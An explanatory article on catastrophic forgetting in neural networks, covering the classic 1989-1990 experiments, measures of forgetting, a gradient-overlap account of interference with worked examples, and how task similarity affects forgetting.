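# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential learning, and partitioned representations as a remedy

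## What is catastrophic forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a neural network trains on something new. It happens when a network uses the same weights for several tasks that it learns one after another. Adjusting the weights to fit the newest task disrupts the values that the older tasks depend on, sometimes within a single pass through the new examples. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the effect in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff described it independently in 1990.

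The networks they studied were small models of human memory, but the problem has persisted beyond those models. Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving throughout its existence, and Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats catastrophic interference as the field's original problem. Most current AI systems lack this ability. A language model ordinarily carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless it keeps notes for itself.

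### Weights, gradient descent and representations

A function approximator is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that someone fits to examples so that it also gives answers for inputs it has not seen. Giving sensible answers for such inputs is generalisation. One of the simplest approximators describes an input $x$ by a list of feature values $\varphi_1(x), \dots, \varphi_n(x)$, multiplies each by its own weight and adds up the results:

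$$f(x) = w_1\varphi_1(x) + w_2\varphi_2(x) + \dots + w_n\varphi_n(x)$$

A system that estimates the price of a flat, for instance, might use the flat's floor area and its distance from the nearest station as features. An input's representation is the list of feature values that a system uses to encode it.

The usual way to fit the weights is gradient descent. Take one example with correct answer $y$ and measure the error as $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - f(x))^2$. The gradient is the list of rates at which $E$ would change if each weight grew a little, and the algorithm moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers $E$. For the formula above, the step is

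$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,(y - f(x))\,\varphi_i(x)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose an input has two features with values 1 and 0, both weights stand at 0.5, the correct answer is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.25. The output is 0.5, which is too low by 0.5, so $w_1$ rises by 0.125 and the output becomes 0.625. The weight $w_2$ stays where it was, because its feature was zero. Training repeats such steps over the whole set of examples many times, and one pass through the set is an epoch. Nothing in the rule refers to any example except the current one.

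A neural network is a function approximator that builds its own features. Its units are arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each unit adds up the activations of the units below it, weighted by the strengths of the connections, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum to get its own activation. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the error for every weight, working backwards from the output. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the hidden units as recoding the input into an internal representation, and repeats Minsky and Papert's point that with the right recoding, a network can compute any mapping from input to output.

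In the exclusive-or problem, the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two inputs with a cut-off can do this, because if each input alone pushes the sum over the cut-off, both together push it further over. Adding a third feature that is 1 only when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2 beside weights of 1 for the others, makes the sum correct in all four cases. The extra feature changes which inputs resemble each other. In a network, similar activations pass through the same weights and produce similar outputs, so the resemblance between representations determines how much learning about one input affects the output for another. Both generalisation and forgetting depend on this effect.

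### Training in sequence and training interleaved

One network can be taught several tasks by interleaved or sequential training. In interleaved training, which McCloskey and Cohen called concurrent, the trainer mixes examples from all the tasks throughout training. Each step changes the weights slightly to suit one task or another, and the weights settle at values that suit them all. In sequential training, the trainer trains the network on task A until it has learned it, then moves to task B and shows it no more examples from A.

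Interleaving old examples with new ones is the standard way to prevent forgetting, but it requires every old example to be available whenever the network learns something new. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, argued that this is rarely possible outside artificial situations, and that people do not need it. His example was his grandfather's handmade wooden kitchen table, which he still remembered vividly after twenty years without seeing it, though he had seen thousands of other tables since. A standard network trained on those thousands of tables, without seeing his grandfather's again, could forget it completely.

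### The arithmetic experiment

McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 paper, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, tested this with school arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, described the network in detail and rebuilt it. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 2,600 weights. Twelve input units encoded each of the two digits in a problem, and four more encoded the operation. Twelve output units encoded the tens digit of the answer, and the other twelve encoded the ones digit. Three neighbouring units represented each digit, so 3 and 4 shared two units, 3 and 5 shared one, and 3 and 6 shared none.

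The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, which run from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it had mastered these, McCloskey and Cohen trained it on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by trial 15 the network answered none of the ones correctly. Most of the loss came in the first two runs through the twos. Hetherington and Seidenberg quote McCloskey and Cohen's figures as 57% after one run and 30% after two.

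Hetherington and Seidenberg replicated this result. They removed the problems that occur in both sets, which left 16 in each, and averaged over five runs. After one epoch of training on the twos, the mean number of correct answers on the ones had dropped from 16 to 8.6, and after five epochs it was 2.8. The same network had no difficulty with all the addition problems when it trained on them in mixed order. The loss therefore came from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity in the network or the difficulty of the sums.

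McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the interference by varying the number of hidden units and the learning rate, training the network for longer on the first set, freezing some of the weights, and changing the target values for the output units. None of these changes reduced it satisfactorily. They concluded that some interference is bound to occur whenever new learning alters weights that were involved in earlier learning, and that more new learning causes more interference.

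Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the result but disputed how widely it applied. They pointed out that children don't learn all the ones and then all the twos in separate blocks. Schoolbooks order sums roughly by size, with a good deal of overlap, and keep drilling old problems while introducing new material. They therefore trained a network in five stages of ten epochs each, gradually adding the twos, threes, fours and fives while slowly phasing out the ones. Thirty-five epochs after the network had last seen a ones problem, and after 2,730 trials on other problems, it still answered 91% of the ones correctly. The gradual schedule clearly makes a great difference, but the ones stayed in the mixture for four of the five stages, which is a form of rehearsal. The experiment therefore leaves open how to prevent forgetting when the old material is no longer available.

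### The comparison with people

The interference was "catastrophic" in comparison with human memory. Barnes and Underwood (1959) had people learn eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective (for example, "dax" and "regal"), until they could give every adjective correctly. The same people then learned new adjectives for the same syllables until they were more than 90% correct. They could still recall about half of the first list. As McLaren (1993) notes in *APECS*, control groups suggested that the passage of time alone did not explain the decline.

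McCloskey and Cohen gave their network the same task. Some input units represented the syllable and others the list it belonged to, so the network had enough information to keep the two adjectives apart. It lost practically all of the first list before it gave its first correct answer on the second. McLaren reproduced the pattern with only two pairs per list. Given "dax" and the first list as input, the network answered "keen", the adjective from the second list, with no sign that it had ever learned "regal". A network could learn both lists when training alternated between them.

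Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar conclusion using recognition tests, in which people study a series of items and then judge whether they have seen a given item before. Ratcliff modelled this with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input, and treated a close copy as recognition. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones, and a single learning trial on new material caused a significant loss. Adding hidden units did not help. Items learned together in a group survived better than items learned singly, but the loss was still large. The models' ability to tell studied items from new ones also declined or failed to improve steadily with more study, whereas people's ability improves.

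This is harder to attribute to an unrealistic schedule. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who had read an early version of Ratcliff's paper, conceded that recognition experiments do present items in strict sequence, and quickly enough to leave little time for rehearsal.

People also overwrite old learning. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) had people and networks learn a rule-based task A, then a task B, and then retested both on A. When the tasks were similar, both groups made more use of what they already knew, but then did worse on A. Barnes and Underwood's subjects, however, did not show the near-total collapse that McCloskey and Cohen's network showed on the same task.

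### How to measure forgetting

The most common measure is accuracy on the old tasks after new training. Write $a_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ when the network has just finished training on task $i$. After the last task, $T$, the forgetting of task $j$ is

$$F_j = a_{j,j} - a_{T,j}$$

In Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 17.5% (2.8 problems out of 16) after five epochs of training on the twos, so $F$ was 82.5 percentage points. The average of $a_{T,j}$ over all tasks measures how much a network can still do at the end of training.

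When a network's output is a pattern of activations, measuring forgetting requires a rule for which outputs count as correct. The early studies relied on exact recognition, which counts an old item as remembered only if its input still produces an output in which every unit is within a set distance of its original target. A tolerance of 0.1 is strict, and one of 0.5 is lenient. McCloskey and Cohen also used a "best match" criterion, which counts an output as correct if it is closer to the right answer than to any other possible answer. Best match is more forgiving, because the output can drift far from its target before another answer becomes closer. The arithmetic network failed even on this criterion.

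Savings measures how much faster a learner masters old material the second time. The idea comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in the 1880s. He counted the attempts he needed to recite a row of 13 nonsense syllables without error, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and counted again. In Murre and Dros's 2015 repetition of his experiment, reproduced in Crump Lab's *Memory I*, a new row took 30 to 32 attempts on average. If learning a row takes 30 attempts and relearning it takes 20, the saving is a third, even if the learner could not recite the row at all after the delay.

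The two kinds of measure can disagree. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a network on the ones and then the twos, until it got only 12.5% of the ones right. Then they retrained it on the ones, mixed with a set of threes that it had never seen. It got 86.3% of the ones right after three epochs and 97.5% after five. Over the first 25 epochs it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes, although a control network trained on both sets from the start learned them equally easily. Some trace of the ones had evidently survived in the weights. *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory* (Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham, 1993) reports the same effect in an expanded version of Ratcliff's experiment, where a standard network kept at least 80% of its original learning by the relearning measure. These results are somewhat reassuring for a theory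 of memory, but they are little use when the right answer is needed immediately and the old examples are no longer available for retraining.

### Stability and plasticity

The experiments reflect a general problem for any system that learns, which must be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep the old. This is called the stability-plasticity problem. French traces a version of it, the "sensitivity–stability" dilemma, to the psychologist Donald Hebb in 1949.

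French placed lookup tables and standard networks trained by backpropagation at opposite ends of the range. A lookup table stores each answer in its own cell. Writing 5 in the cell for 2 + 3 cannot disturb the 4 in the cell for 1 + 3, so the table is perfectly stable. But it cannot answer 6 + 3 until someone fills in that cell, and a slightly garbled input matches no cell. In a standard network, representations overlap heavily and every answer depends on the same weights. This allows the network to handle new and degraded inputs, but it also means that the next round of training can disrupt anything the network has learned. McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network is an example.

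French pointed to some older memory models as evidence that a system need not give up generalisation in exact proportion to the stability it gains. One was Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which spreads each item over many storage locations, but only a small fraction of the total. Such models learn items in sequence, generalise to new inputs, and lose old items gradually. According to French, they do this by keeping the representations of different items largely separate while still letting stored items influence how new ones are stored.

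## Why does learning a new task overwrite an old one?

A gradient step changes weights that other inputs also use, so it changes the outputs for those inputs too. The size of this change depends on how wrong the network was about the current example and how much the representations of the two inputs overlap. For a weighted sum of features, this relation is exact.

### The effect of one step

Write the weighted sum as a dot product, $f(x) = w\cdot\varphi(x)$, and let $e(x) = y - f(x)$ be the error on an input $x$. A gradient step on $x$ then adds $\eta\,e(x)\,\varphi(x)$ to the weights. The output for any other input $x'$ is $w\cdot\varphi(x')$, so the step changes it by

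$$\Delta f(x') = \eta\; e(x)\; \varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$$

The dot product $\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ is the overlap between the two inputs. If no feature is active for both, the overlap is zero and the step leaves $f(x')$ unchanged. If the same features are strongly active for both, $f(x')$ changes about as much as $f(x)$ does. French measured the overlap of hidden-unit activations in a related way.

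This term produces both generalisation and interference. Suppose a system underestimates the price of a large flat, and a gradient step raises the weight on floor area. Its estimates for all other large flats rise too. This is generalisation if those estimates were also too low, but interference if an estimate was already right, as it might be for a large flat in a cheaper town.

The targets decide which of the two occurs. Call the overlap $K$. The squared error on $x'$ then changes by

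$$\Delta E(x') = -\eta\,e(x)\,e(x')\,K + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 e(x)^2K^2$$

For small steps the first term usually dominates. If the overlap is positive, a step on $x$ helps $x'$ when both outputs were too low or both too high, and hurts it when one was too low and the other too high. *Stiffness* (2019) gives the equivalent for any network. A gradient step on one example changes the loss on another by minus the step size times the dot product of their loss gradients, plus terms in the square of the step size. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) similarly defines transfer as loss gradients that point in similar directions and interference as loss gradients that point in opposite directions.

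The most important case for forgetting is when the network has already learned $x'$ perfectly. Then $e(x') = 0$, so the first term disappears and the second is positive or zero. Any change in the output at $x'$, in either direction, therefore increases the loss. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, proves a general version of this. If a network of any design has fitted task A without error, its forgetting of A under squared loss is half the mean squared change in its outputs on A's inputs. New training can therefore improve performance on an old task only if the network had not learned that task perfectly.

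### An example with three features

Suppose input $a$ has the representation $(1, 1, 0)$ and target 1, and input $b$ has the representation $(0, 1, 1)$ and target −1. They share the middle feature, so their overlap is 1. All weights start at zero. The system trains on $a$ until the error is gone, then does the same with $b$.

Each step on $a$ adds some multiple of $(1, 1, 0)$, so the first two weights rise together until they add up to 1, at 0.5 each. The output for $b$ is now 0.5, before any training on $b$. Since the target for $b$ is −1, the error is −1.5. Steps on $b$ add multiples of $(0, 1, 1)$, which lowers the second and third weights by 0.75 each. The output for $b$ is then correct, but the output for $a$ has dropped from 1 to 0.25.

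| Stage | Weights | Output for $a$ (target 1) | Output for $b$ (target −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After learning $a$ | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After learning $b$ | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 |
| After relearning $a$ | (0.875, 0.125, −0.75) | 1 | −0.625 |
| After relearning $b$ | (0.875, −0.0625, −0.9375) | 0.8125 | −1 |
| Weights that fit both | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 |

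The weights $(1, 0, -1)$ would have fitted both inputs, but gradient descent did not find them because it was fitting only the current task. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses this procedure. When a linear model has more weights than a task needs, gradient descent ends at the weights that fit the task and are nearest to those left by the previous task. Here, the nearest weights that fit $b$ do not fit $a$.

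Their analysis also explains the lower half of the table. If one set of weights solves all the tasks, training on any of them never moves the weights further from that joint solution. In the example, the squared distance from $(1, 0, -1)$ falls from 2 at the start to 1.5 after learning $a$ and 0.375 after learning $b$. Learning $b$ therefore brought the weights closer to a solution for both inputs, even though it ruined the answer for $a$. Alternating between the two inputs halves the remaining error at every switch, which is why interleaved training succeeds.

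Learning tasks one after another can cause severe forgetting even when one set of weights could solve all of them. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of such tasks in which, after a single pass, the average error on the earlier tasks is arbitrarily close to the largest possible value.

Changing the target for $b$ shows the benefit of overlap. If $b$'s target were 1, learning $a$ would already have moved the output for $b$ from 0 to 0.5. Correcting the remaining error of 0.5 would push the output for $a$ to 1.25, which is a third of the damage in the original case. If $b$'s target were 0.5, the output for $b$ would already be correct after learning $a$, so the output for $a$ would not change.

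The middle feature causes all the forgetting. It is on for both inputs, so it cannot help tell them apart, and its weight in the joint solution is zero. But gradient descent changes the weight of every active feature, informative or not. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) identifies a similar worst case for features inside a network, where an old feature that is active during the new task but uninformative about it undergoes destructive updates.

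### Forgetting without a shortage of room

A network that has reached its memory capacity can store a new item only by losing an old one, but this is a different problem from catastrophic forgetting. Memory capacity is the largest number of input-output pairs that a network can store exactly. *A sparse code increases the speed and efficiency of neuro-dynamic programming* (Loxley, 2020) shows that, for a weighted sum of features, this capacity equals the rank of the table of feature values with one row per input. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. It cannot exceed the number of weights, and it is lower when features are correlated and so partly repeat each other.

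The example has three weights and two independent rows, so there is room for a third pair, yet forgetting still occurred. Loxley likewise writes that, when control tasks are learned in sequence, overlap with a new task undoes an earlier one "even when below memory capacity".

If a network can learn all its tasks through interleaved training, some set of weights fits them all, so limited capacity can't be why it forgets when it learns them in sequence. This was the case for McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) uses the same reasoning to rule out limited capacity as the cause of forgetting in deep networks.

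Störk's analysis separates the two problems by their geometry. Suppose that each of $T$ tasks uses $r$ independent directions among $d$ features. Room runs out when $Tr$ reaches about $d$. Even well before that point, a new task can cause forgetting, and it does so exactly when its weight changes have a component along the directions that an old task uses. In the example, removing from $\varphi(b)$ its component along $\varphi(a)$ leaves a safe direction, $(-0.5, 0.5, 1)$. Moving the weights along it does not affect the output for $a$, and moving far enough to correct $b$ gives $(1, 0, -1)$. Ordinary gradient descent does not follow this direction because it keeps no record of $\varphi(a)$.

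According to Van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and others suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. Under the formula, the total change at an old input is the sum of $\eta\,e(x)\,\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')$ over all the steps on new examples, which stays small only if the terms have mixed signs. In the three-feature example, every step on $b$ has a negative error and the same positive overlap with $a$, so all the terms are negative and do not cancel.

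### From features to gradients

In a deep network the features are themselves products of the weights, so there is no fixed list $\varphi(x)$. The derivation still works if the gradient of the output takes the place of the features. Let $\nabla f(x)$ be the list of rates at which the output for $x$ would change if each weight in the network grew a little. For a weighted sum of features, this list is just $\varphi(x)$. For any network, a small step on $x$ changes the output for $x'$ by approximately

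$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\; e(x)\; \nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

The dot product of the two gradients is called the tangent kernel. It runs over all the weights, so any layer can contribute to it. The gradient for a single connection is the activation of the unit below it multiplied by an error signal that backpropagation sends to the unit above. Kallel, Jamoussi and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this fact to trace interference through hidden layers. In a fully connected network, leaving aside the constant terms, it splits the kernel into one product per layer:

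$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = \sum_{\text{layers}} (h\cdot h')\,(\delta\cdot\delta')$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are the activations that enter a layer for the two inputs, and $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the signals backpropagated to it. Two inputs interfere through a layer when they activate some of the same units below it and depend on some of the same units above it. If either overlap is zero, that layer causes no interference between them.

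Kallel and colleagues looked for this overlap in three networks that each learned four tasks in sequence: a small network imitating robot-arm movements, an image classifier, and the language model GPT-2, which they trained from scratch on English, mathematics, code and German. They split each weight matrix into directions and picked those that stand out from what a random matrix would contain, which they assumed training had built. Before training on a new task began, its inputs and error signals already overlapped strongly with the directions built by earlier tasks. Undoing the part of a later task's weight changes that involved these directions lowered the loss on earlier tasks in 16 of 18 comparisons. Undoing changes along an equal number of randomly chosen other directions restored far less of the earlier performance. New tasks therefore appear to reuse the directions that store earlier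 learning.

The tangent-kernel formula is exact only for a vanishingly small step, because the gradients change as the weights do. In very wide networks they change so little that the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2020) derives the forgetting of an entire task in this setting. It depends on how strongly the old task's data vary along each direction in gradient space, how far those directions overlap with the new task's, and how much of the new task the network still has to learn. If the network already performs the new task perfectly, it forgets nothing. Later tasks can also happen to reverse forgetting caused by earlier ones.

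Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, turn this kind of expression into a forecast that they can compute before training on the new task starts. Let $K_{AB}$ be the kernel between old and new examples, $K_{BB}$ the kernel among the new examples, and $r_B$ the network's outputs on the new examples minus their targets. The predicted change in the old outputs is

$$\Delta f_A = -K_{AB}\,K_{BB}^{-1}\,r_B$$

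In the three-feature example, $K_{AB}$ is 1, $K_{BB}$ is 2 and $r_B$ is 1.5, which gives −0.75, the drop in the table. Hidekel and Raviv tested the prediction on sequences of tasks made from handwritten digits and small photographs. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes was above 0.99, where 1 means the two lists of changes point in the same direction. The prediction is exact when the features are frozen and only the network's last layer is trained.

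How far this extends to full training of deep networks is less clear. Störk found that predictions based on frozen features degraded with depth, until their correlation with actual forgetting was only about 0.4. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2024) avoids the frozen-feature assumption and still finds that forgetting of earlier tasks grows with the overlap between the tasks' inputs and with the conflict between their rules. Its theory becomes much like the tangent-kernel one in the special case where the network makes the smallest weight change that fits the new task. The formula probably describes the mechanism reliably but predicts the amount of forgetting only roughly.

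The same mechanism appears in language models. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on questions the models had got wrong, then checked the ones they had got right. Some of these known questions had loss gradients that opposed those of the new ones, and most of the forgetting in this group occurred in the third with the strongest opposition. A known answer can still have a loss gradient because a model rarely gives the right words a probability of exactly 1.

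### Weights that act everywhere

Whether two inputs overlap depends largely on how much of the input space each weight affects. *KASAM* (van Deventer, Janse van Rensburg and Bosman, 2022) distinguishes globally shared weights, which affect the output for every input, from localised weights, which affect it only in a small region. In the paper's example, a straight line, $f(x) = w_0 + w_1x$, is trained on data for one task and then on data for another, and it promptly loses the first task as it adapts to the second.

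The interference formula explains this overwriting. The features are 1 and $x$, so the overlap between two inputs is $1 + xx'$. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the overlap is always at least 1, so an update at one input also changes the output at every other. Suppose the first task is to output 0 on the left half of the range and the second is to output $2x - 1$ on the right half. Fitting the second task sets the weights to −1 and 2, which changes the output at $x = 0$ from 0 to −1.

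A straight line cannot fit both tasks, so a fair test needs a third feature that is zero on the left half and equals $x - 0.5$ on the right. With a weight of 2 on the new feature and zero on the others, the model fits both tasks perfectly. But if it learns the left half first and then the right, gradient descent changes all three weights. They end at about −0.44, 0.89 and 1.11, and the output at $x = 0$ falls to −0.44. The added capacity reduces the damage by more than half, and the rest comes from the two original weights, which affect both halves. If training had changed only the new feature's weight, the left half would have stayed intact.

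In many standard approximators, every weight is global, meaning that it affects the output almost everywhere. A polynomial multiplies its weights by powers of $x$, and a Fourier series multiplies them by sines and cosines, all of which are zero only at isolated points. Van Deventer and colleagues instead build networks that resist forgetting from B-splines, small bumps that are each zero outside a short stretch of the input range. A lookup table is the extreme case of a local approximator, since each weight affects the output in only one cell.

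Two inputs can share global weights without interfering. The representations $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ use the same two weights, but their dot product is zero because the contributions cancel. Van Deventer and Bosman (2024), in *Distal Interference*, point out that this cancellation is fragile. Rounding errors can upset it, and so can training algorithms that rescale the gradient before applying it. Representations that are never nonzero in the same position avoid this problem, because every term in their dot product is already zero.

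### Interference at a distance

A network cannot generalise without some interference between neighbouring inputs. Interference between distant inputs is harder to justify. Van Deventer and Bosman call this distal interference, and define it as the total change in the output, after a training step at one point, over all inputs further than a chosen distance from that point. Ideally, training at one point would change the output only at nearby points, but nothing in an ordinary network enforces this.

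They measured the effect on a unit square in 100 trials. In each, they trained a freshly initialised model on one random point for a single epoch and compared its outputs before and after at 100,000 other points. One of the models was a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and pass positive input through unchanged. Its output changed by 0.0216 on average over the square, and 0.0198 of this came from points more than 0.1 away from the training point in at least one coordinate. That share is large mainly because most of the square is that far away, but the average change at a distant point was still about two-fifths of that at a close one. A lookup table with 20 divisions per side changed only in the cell that contained the training point.

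The models were trained on a square divided into 16 regions, one region after another, with 1,000 examples in each. The target was a smooth chequerboard pattern, which the ReLU networks learned easily when examples from the whole square arrived together. When trained region by region, these networks ended up accurate on roughly the last two regions, and only the lookup table remained accurate on all 16.

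Other evidence suggests that neural networks are more local than this implies. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, also measured how a training step at one point changes the prediction at another. On two artificial data sets, the change in a ReLU network fell steadily with distance, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.92. In networks of the same size without the nonlinearity, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14. They explain the difference with a formula for two-layer networks, which is a special case of the layer-by-layer product above. The change at $x'$ is proportional to the number of hidden units that are active for both inputs, and similar inputs tend to activate the same units. In a linear network, the change doesn't depend on shared active units, so a step at one point can have a large effect far away.

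He and Su also found that networks with pre-trained weights are more local than randomly initialised ones. Van Deventer and Bosman's single-step measurements all start from random weights, so they may overstate the distal effect in a trained network. The sequential test does not have this weakness, and the ReLU networks failed it. A small distal effect is enough to destroy old learning if thousands of steps repeat it in the same direction and no old examples correct it.

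Language models show a loosely similar effect. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes tests that insert a new text into a model by gradient updates and then check prompts on other matters. Some of the new knowledge "bleeds" into unrelated contexts, and measurements on the model and the text can predict how much. The similarity is loose because texts have no distance as clear-cut as that between two points on a square.

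## Which tasks interfere most, and is the old knowledge destroyed?

Two tasks interfere most when they are partly similar. By the interference formula, tasks with no overlap cause no forgetting. A second task identical to the first causes none either, because training on it just continues the earlier training. For the simplest pair of tasks, a short calculation gives the degree of similarity at which forgetting peaks.

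### The angle between two tasks

Suppose each task has a single training example. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are vectors of feature values scaled to length 1, with angle $\theta$ between them, so their overlap $x_1\cdot x_2$ is $\cos\theta$. Suppose also that one set of weights $w^*$ gives the right answer to both. The learner starts from zero weights and trains on each task until the error is zero.

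Let $u$ be the direction perpendicular to $x_1$ in the plane containing both inputs. Then $x_2 = \cos\theta\,x_1 + \sin\theta\,u$. Only the part of $w^*$ in that plane affects either answer, so we can write $w^* = a\,x_1 + b\,u$. The right answer is $a$ for the first task and $a\cos\theta + b\sin\theta$ for the second.

Training on $x_1$ moves the weights only along $x_1$, so it stops at $a\,x_1$. For the second input these weights give $a\cos\theta$, which is $b\sin\theta$ short of the right answer. Training on $x_2$ closes the gap by adding $b\sin\theta\,x_2$ to the weights. This also changes the output for the first input, by the same amount multiplied by the overlap. The squared error on the first task, which was zero, becomes

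$$L_1 = b^2\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \tfrac{1}{4}b^2\sin^2 2\theta$$

The sine measures how much correction the second task requires, and the cosine measures how much of that correction carries over to the first task. Interference is small when the inputs are nearly parallel, because there is little to correct, and when they are nearly perpendicular, because little of the correction carries over. The product is greatest at 45 degrees, where the squared error on the first task reaches $b^2/4$. The squared error is three-quarters of that at 30 or 60 degrees and a quarter of it at 15 or 75 degrees.

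The inputs in the earlier three-feature example are 60 degrees apart. There $b^2$ is 1.5 and the inputs have squared length 2 instead of 1, so the error is $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.5625$. This matches the earlier result, where the output for $a$ fell by 0.75, giving a squared error of $0.75^2 = 0.5625$.

The 45-degree result depends on holding $b$ fixed while the angle changes. If the targets stay at 1 and −1 instead, the squared error on the first task is $(1+\cos\theta)^2\cos^2\theta$, which rises towards 4 as the inputs become parallel. Meanwhile $b$ grows without limit, because only very large weights can produce opposite outputs for nearly identical inputs. So intermediate similarity is worst when moderate weights can solve both tasks, but when the tasks contradict each other, interference increases as the inputs become more similar.

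Shan and colleagues found this second pattern in wide networks. For a fixed difference between two rules, forgetting was worst when the inputs were identical. Over a long sequence of tasks, the error on the first task rose towards a ceiling. Input similarity mainly determined how fast the error rose, and rule similarity mainly determined how high the ceiling was.

### Sequential training as repeated projection

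Evron and colleagues extend the calculation to tasks with many examples. If a linear model has weights to spare, the solutions to one task form a flat surface, which in two dimensions is a line. If all the tasks have a joint solution $w^*$, every one of these surfaces passes through it. Since gradient descent stops at the nearest weights that fit the current task, it in effect drops a perpendicular onto that task's surface. Mathematicians call this a projection. Writing $P_t$ for the projection belonging to task $t$, one round of training is

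$$w_t - w^* = P_t\,(w_{t-1} - w^*)$$

Learning a sequence of tasks is then a series of projections, and how much the model forgets an old task depends on how far the final point is from that task's surface.

Two tasks with many examples have several angles between them, called principal angles. Evron and colleagues prove that the second task causes no forgetting, whatever the targets, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees. This includes the case where each of the second task's inputs is a linear combination of the first task's inputs, and the case where the two tasks' inputs are perpendicular.

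A slow drift through similar tasks can cause more forgetting than an abrupt change, and this explains the near-total forgetting in Evron and colleagues' worst-case sequences. If the tasks' solution lines fan out from $w^*$, each turned one degree from the last, then each projection multiplies the distance to $w^*$ by the cosine of one degree, and 90 projections shorten it by only 1.4%. But the last line is at right angles to the first, so all of the remaining distance counts as error on the first task. The squared error on that task is 97% of the squared distance between the weights and $w^*$ when the learner left it. A learner that went straight from the first task to the last would have landed on $w^*$ and forgotten nothing. Evron and colleagues place most of the tasks close to the first one, so nearly all of them are forgotten almost completely.

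When a learner alternates between two tasks, the angle between them that causes the most forgetting shrinks with repetition, from 45 degrees after one pass through both tasks to 30 degrees after two and about 18 degrees after five. Nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each pass also reverses little of it. With enough repetition, in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting tends to zero.

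### How much room the network has

A network with barely enough weights behaves differently. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) analyses a linear model that learns one task and then a randomly rotated copy of it. The rotation affects a fraction $\alpha$ of the dimensions, so $\alpha = 0$ gives the same task again and $\alpha = 1$ gives the least similar one. The paper measures forgetting as a share of the largest error that a model with all its weights at zero could make.

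When the model has far more weights than the data need, the expected forgetting in the worst case is $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$. This peaks at 0.0625 at half rotation ($\alpha = 1/2$), and adding more weights does not remove it. When the data use every available dimension, the expected forgetting in the worst case is $2\alpha$, which rises steadily as the tasks become less similar. In that case, at $\alpha = 1$, the model does twice as badly on the first task as it would if all its weights were zero.

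The difference arises because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so after a full rotation the new task barely interferes with the old one. In two dimensions, a random direction is typically about 45 degrees from any other, the angle that causes the most forgetting. When the data fill the whole space, one set of weights also usually can't solve both tasks, so the forgetting partly reflects a lack of capacity. In the intermediate case, where the data use a tenth of the dimensions, a full rotation causes forgetting of about 0.12.

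Goldfarb and colleagues then trained small networks on handwritten digits, scrambling a square of pixels in the centre of each 28-by-28 image to create new tasks. Networks with 400 units per hidden layer forgot most when the scrambled square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, and less when it covered the whole image. With only 20 units per layer, the peak at intermediate sizes was weaker, and scrambling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as scrambling part of it. This agrees with the theory, although the number of units in a network is only loosely related to the number of spare dimensions in a linear model.

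### Similarity in deep networks

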